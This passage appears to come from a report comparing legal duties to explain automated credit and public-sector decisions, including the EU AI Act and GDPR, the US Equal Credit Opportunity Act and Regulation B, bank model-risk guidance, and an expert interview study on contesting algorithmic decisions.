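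*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed part of the AI Act in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit assessment, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Article 13 was postponed to the same dates.

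The Digital Omnibus on AI did not postpone Article 86 of the AI Act, which has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that the delay covers three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a later chapter. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the Omnibus did postpone the article that classifies systems as high-risk. The most natural reading is that nobody can use Article 86 against a lender before December 2027. An applicant could argue that credit scoring is already on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which the Omnibus did not postpone, but no court has had much time to consider this argument.

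A high-risk system already in use when the rules start to apply comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that installs its model in 2027 and leaves the design alone might therefore never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design hasn't changed. A formula as simple as the bank's may also not count as an "AI system" at all, since the Act defines one by its ability to infer how to generate outputs.

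A provider that breaches Article 13 risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for smaller companies, whichever is lower). Article 86 is not among the provisions that carry this fine, so the penalty for breaching it depends on national rules.

For consumer loans, a separate EU directive from 2023 may fill much of the gap. It gives borrowers a right to an explanation and human review when a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness, even if a person makes the final decision. The directive as adopted applies from 20 November 2026.

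### A right to reasonable inferences

None of these EU explanation rights obliges the bank to defend its use of postcodes. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a duty of that kind in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019). Before an organisation draws a high-risk inference about someone, it would have to show three things:

1. The data are an acceptable basis for the inference.
2. The inference is relevant to the decision and acceptable for that purpose.
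3. The data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

"A Right to Reasonable Inferences" defines high-risk inferences as those that are hard to verify, such as predictions, and that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation. Under its proposal, the person affected could challenge an inference she considered unreasonable.

This is a justifiability duty because the first two conditions depend on norms outside the model. The bank could easily meet the second condition, since the risk of default is plainly relevant to a loan. It could support the third by comparing its estimates with what happened to past borrowers. For the first, it would have to argue, before refusing anyone, that postcodes are a fair basis for judging whether people will repay.

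Existing data-protection law gives people more control over a model's input data than over its conclusions. The applicant can have a wrong income corrected, but a 31% risk calculated properly from correct data is much harder to challenge. Wachter and Mittelstadt traced this weakness partly to earlier rulings in which the Court of Justice treated the quality of an assessment as a matter for other laws. The 2025 ruling gives CK an explanation she can use to contest her score, but it sets no standard for deciding when a score is unreasonable.

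The GDPR does have one rule about the grounds for automated decisions. They may not be based on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, except under strict conditions. Postcodes don't count as sensitive data, even though they can correlate closely with ethnic origin. The proposal would cover postcodes, but it wouldn't settle who decides which grounds are acceptable, and a bank and its applicants would often disagree.

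### Credit refusals and bank models in the United States

Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires the stated reasons to be the principal ones. The lender can't just write that she failed to meet its internal standards or didn't reach a qualifying score.

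According to the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored. The lender must disclose a principal reason even if the applicant wouldn't understand how it relates to creditworthiness. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to be helpful.

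Under the commentary, the lender can choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with either the average for all applicants or the average for those who only just passed. Suppose a US bank used the loan formula, and applicants who only just passed had an average income of 32,000 and an average of 2.1 missed payments, and 30% of them lived in postcode group 1. The table shows how much each factor raised the refused applicant's log-odds of default under each comparison.

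| Factor | Compared with all applicants | Compared with those who only just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.3 | +0.06 |
| Missed payments | +1.2 | −0.08 |
| Postcode group | +0.4 | +0.35 |

The first method identifies missed payments as the main reason for her refusal, while the second identifies her postcode and rates her payment record slightly better than the comparison group's. The second method suits her case better because it isolates what separates her from people the bank accepted. A bank that preferred not to mention postcodes could choose the first method and argue that the postcode's 0.4 is too small to be a principal reason. But the postcode tipped the decision, and a regulator might well disagree.

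Either way, the notice would be much shorter than the European letter. It might list only "delinquent credit obligations" and "location of residence", leaving out the 31%, the 25% limit and what would have changed the result. Both sets of rules require the bank to give a truthful account, but not to show that postcodes are a good reason. But the US Act forbids lenders to discriminate on grounds such as race and sex, so an accurate notice can reveal an unlawful refusal.

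Bank supervisors ask for more justification than an applicant ever sees. In guidance issued in 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency called on banks to validate their models by evaluating whether they are conceptually sound, monitoring them in use, and comparing their predictions with actual outcomes. To show conceptual soundness, a bank needs documents and evidence that support its choice of method and variables. People independent of the developers should be able to challenge the model and get it changed.

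The guidance on model risk applies both requirements to the model as a whole. Reviewers need to understand what the model does, and the bank has to defend its design. Reviewers would ask why the formula includes postcodes, and a good fit to past loans would be a weak answer on its own. But the guidance covers the risk that a bad model poses to the bank, so an accurate model that treats applicants unfairly could pass this part of the review.

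Regulators can change regulations, commentary and guidance without new legislation. This section's description of model validation follows the 2011 text, so a bank should check whether a later version has replaced it.

### Reasons from public bodies

Public bodies must often give people reasons for their decisions, whether or not they use software. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights places this duty on EU institutions. The European Convention on Human Rights requires courts to give reasoned judgments, although Metikoš and van Domselaar note that no case law yet clarifies what this means for courts that use AI.

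The US Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943) that courts must judge an agency's order on the grounds the agency gave for it. If those grounds are inadequate, a court can't uphold the order on better ones that the agency's lawyers find later. But an agency could still have a language model write plausible grounds at the time of each decision, and those grounds might have nothing to do with the score that prompted the decision.

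Pamuk describes a case in which the government told the public very little. In March 2025, the US State Department announced that it would use AI to find foreign students whose social media accounts suggested support for terrorist groups, and that it would revoke their visas. It reportedly revoked 1,400 visas in the first month and a half. The department first cited a 1952 immigration law and later mentioned only a criminal-records check. It did not show the students any evidence or explain what the AI tool had contributed.

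She argues that governments should instead justify the whole system, in terms the public can understand and by standards that citizens have settled politically. Publishing technical details would mostly empower the experts who can read them, and individual explanations would leave the policy itself unexamined. A justification of the whole system would let the public ask why the government is searching students' posts. But a student whom the software had confused with somebody else would still need reasons for her own case.

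The duties sort as follows.

| Duty | Who receives the information | What it demands | Must the reasons be good ones? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Articles 15 and 22 | The person affected | An account of what was actually applied | No, apart from limits on sensitive data |
| AI Act Article 13 | The organisation using the system | An account that lets it interpret the output | No |
| AI Act Article 86 | The person affected | Both, in outline | No |
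| US credit notices | The applicant | Reasons that match the factors used | No, but some grounds are forbidden |
| US model guidance of 2011 | The bank and its supervisors | Both, for the whole model | Yes, as regards the model's design |
| Public bodies' duty to give reasons | The person affected and reviewing courts | Reasons | Yes, if a court reviews them |
| Right to reasonable inferences (proposed) | The person affected | Reasons, in advance | Yes |

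### How experts connect explanation and challenge

*Two Means to an End Goal* reports interviews with 14 European experts on AI regulation, some of whom had helped draft laws or technical standards. The experts sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest decisions. They then advised on a logistic regression that a French benefits agency uses to predict welfare fraud. The model covers 13 million households, and the agency investigates about 100,000 of them a year.

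The experts used "explainability" to mean both understanding how a system works and understanding the norms and reasons behind its decisions and its use. One observed that lawyers expect an explanation to give reasons, and that it is unclear how far current techniques can supply them. Another said that describing a system doesn't show that a decision is correct, so "you need to justify" the decision as well.

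Most experts treated explanation as a precondition for challenging a decision, but they knew much more about explanation than about challenges. They often put the cards on explanation into a single group but scattered the cards on contesting decisions among appeals, audits, corrections and court cases. One expert thought data-protection law was so well known that people use it for problems that other laws would handle better.

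The experts disagreed less about the limits of both. If the French agency had chosen indicators that single out poor households, a claimant could receive a perfect explanation and still lose, because the software had followed its rules. One expert said such a claimant "doesn't stand a chance". Several thought groups should challenge patterns of decisions together, for instance through class actions. Another warned that an agency that explained itself properly would be "submerged by requests", though this could also be a sign that many people had grounds for complaint.

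Fourteen experts, recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts, can't represent regulators in general, and they were giving advice, not handling complaints. Lyons and colleagues cite some evidence on complaints, from a survey of 519 social media users. Of these, 230 had appealed against a platform's moderation decision, and many had difficulties, such as finding no instructions or getting no reply. The GDPR's right to contest could run into similar problems, because official guidance suggests an internal review by the organisation that made the decision (the bank, in the loan applicant's case) but doesn't specify how to carry it out.
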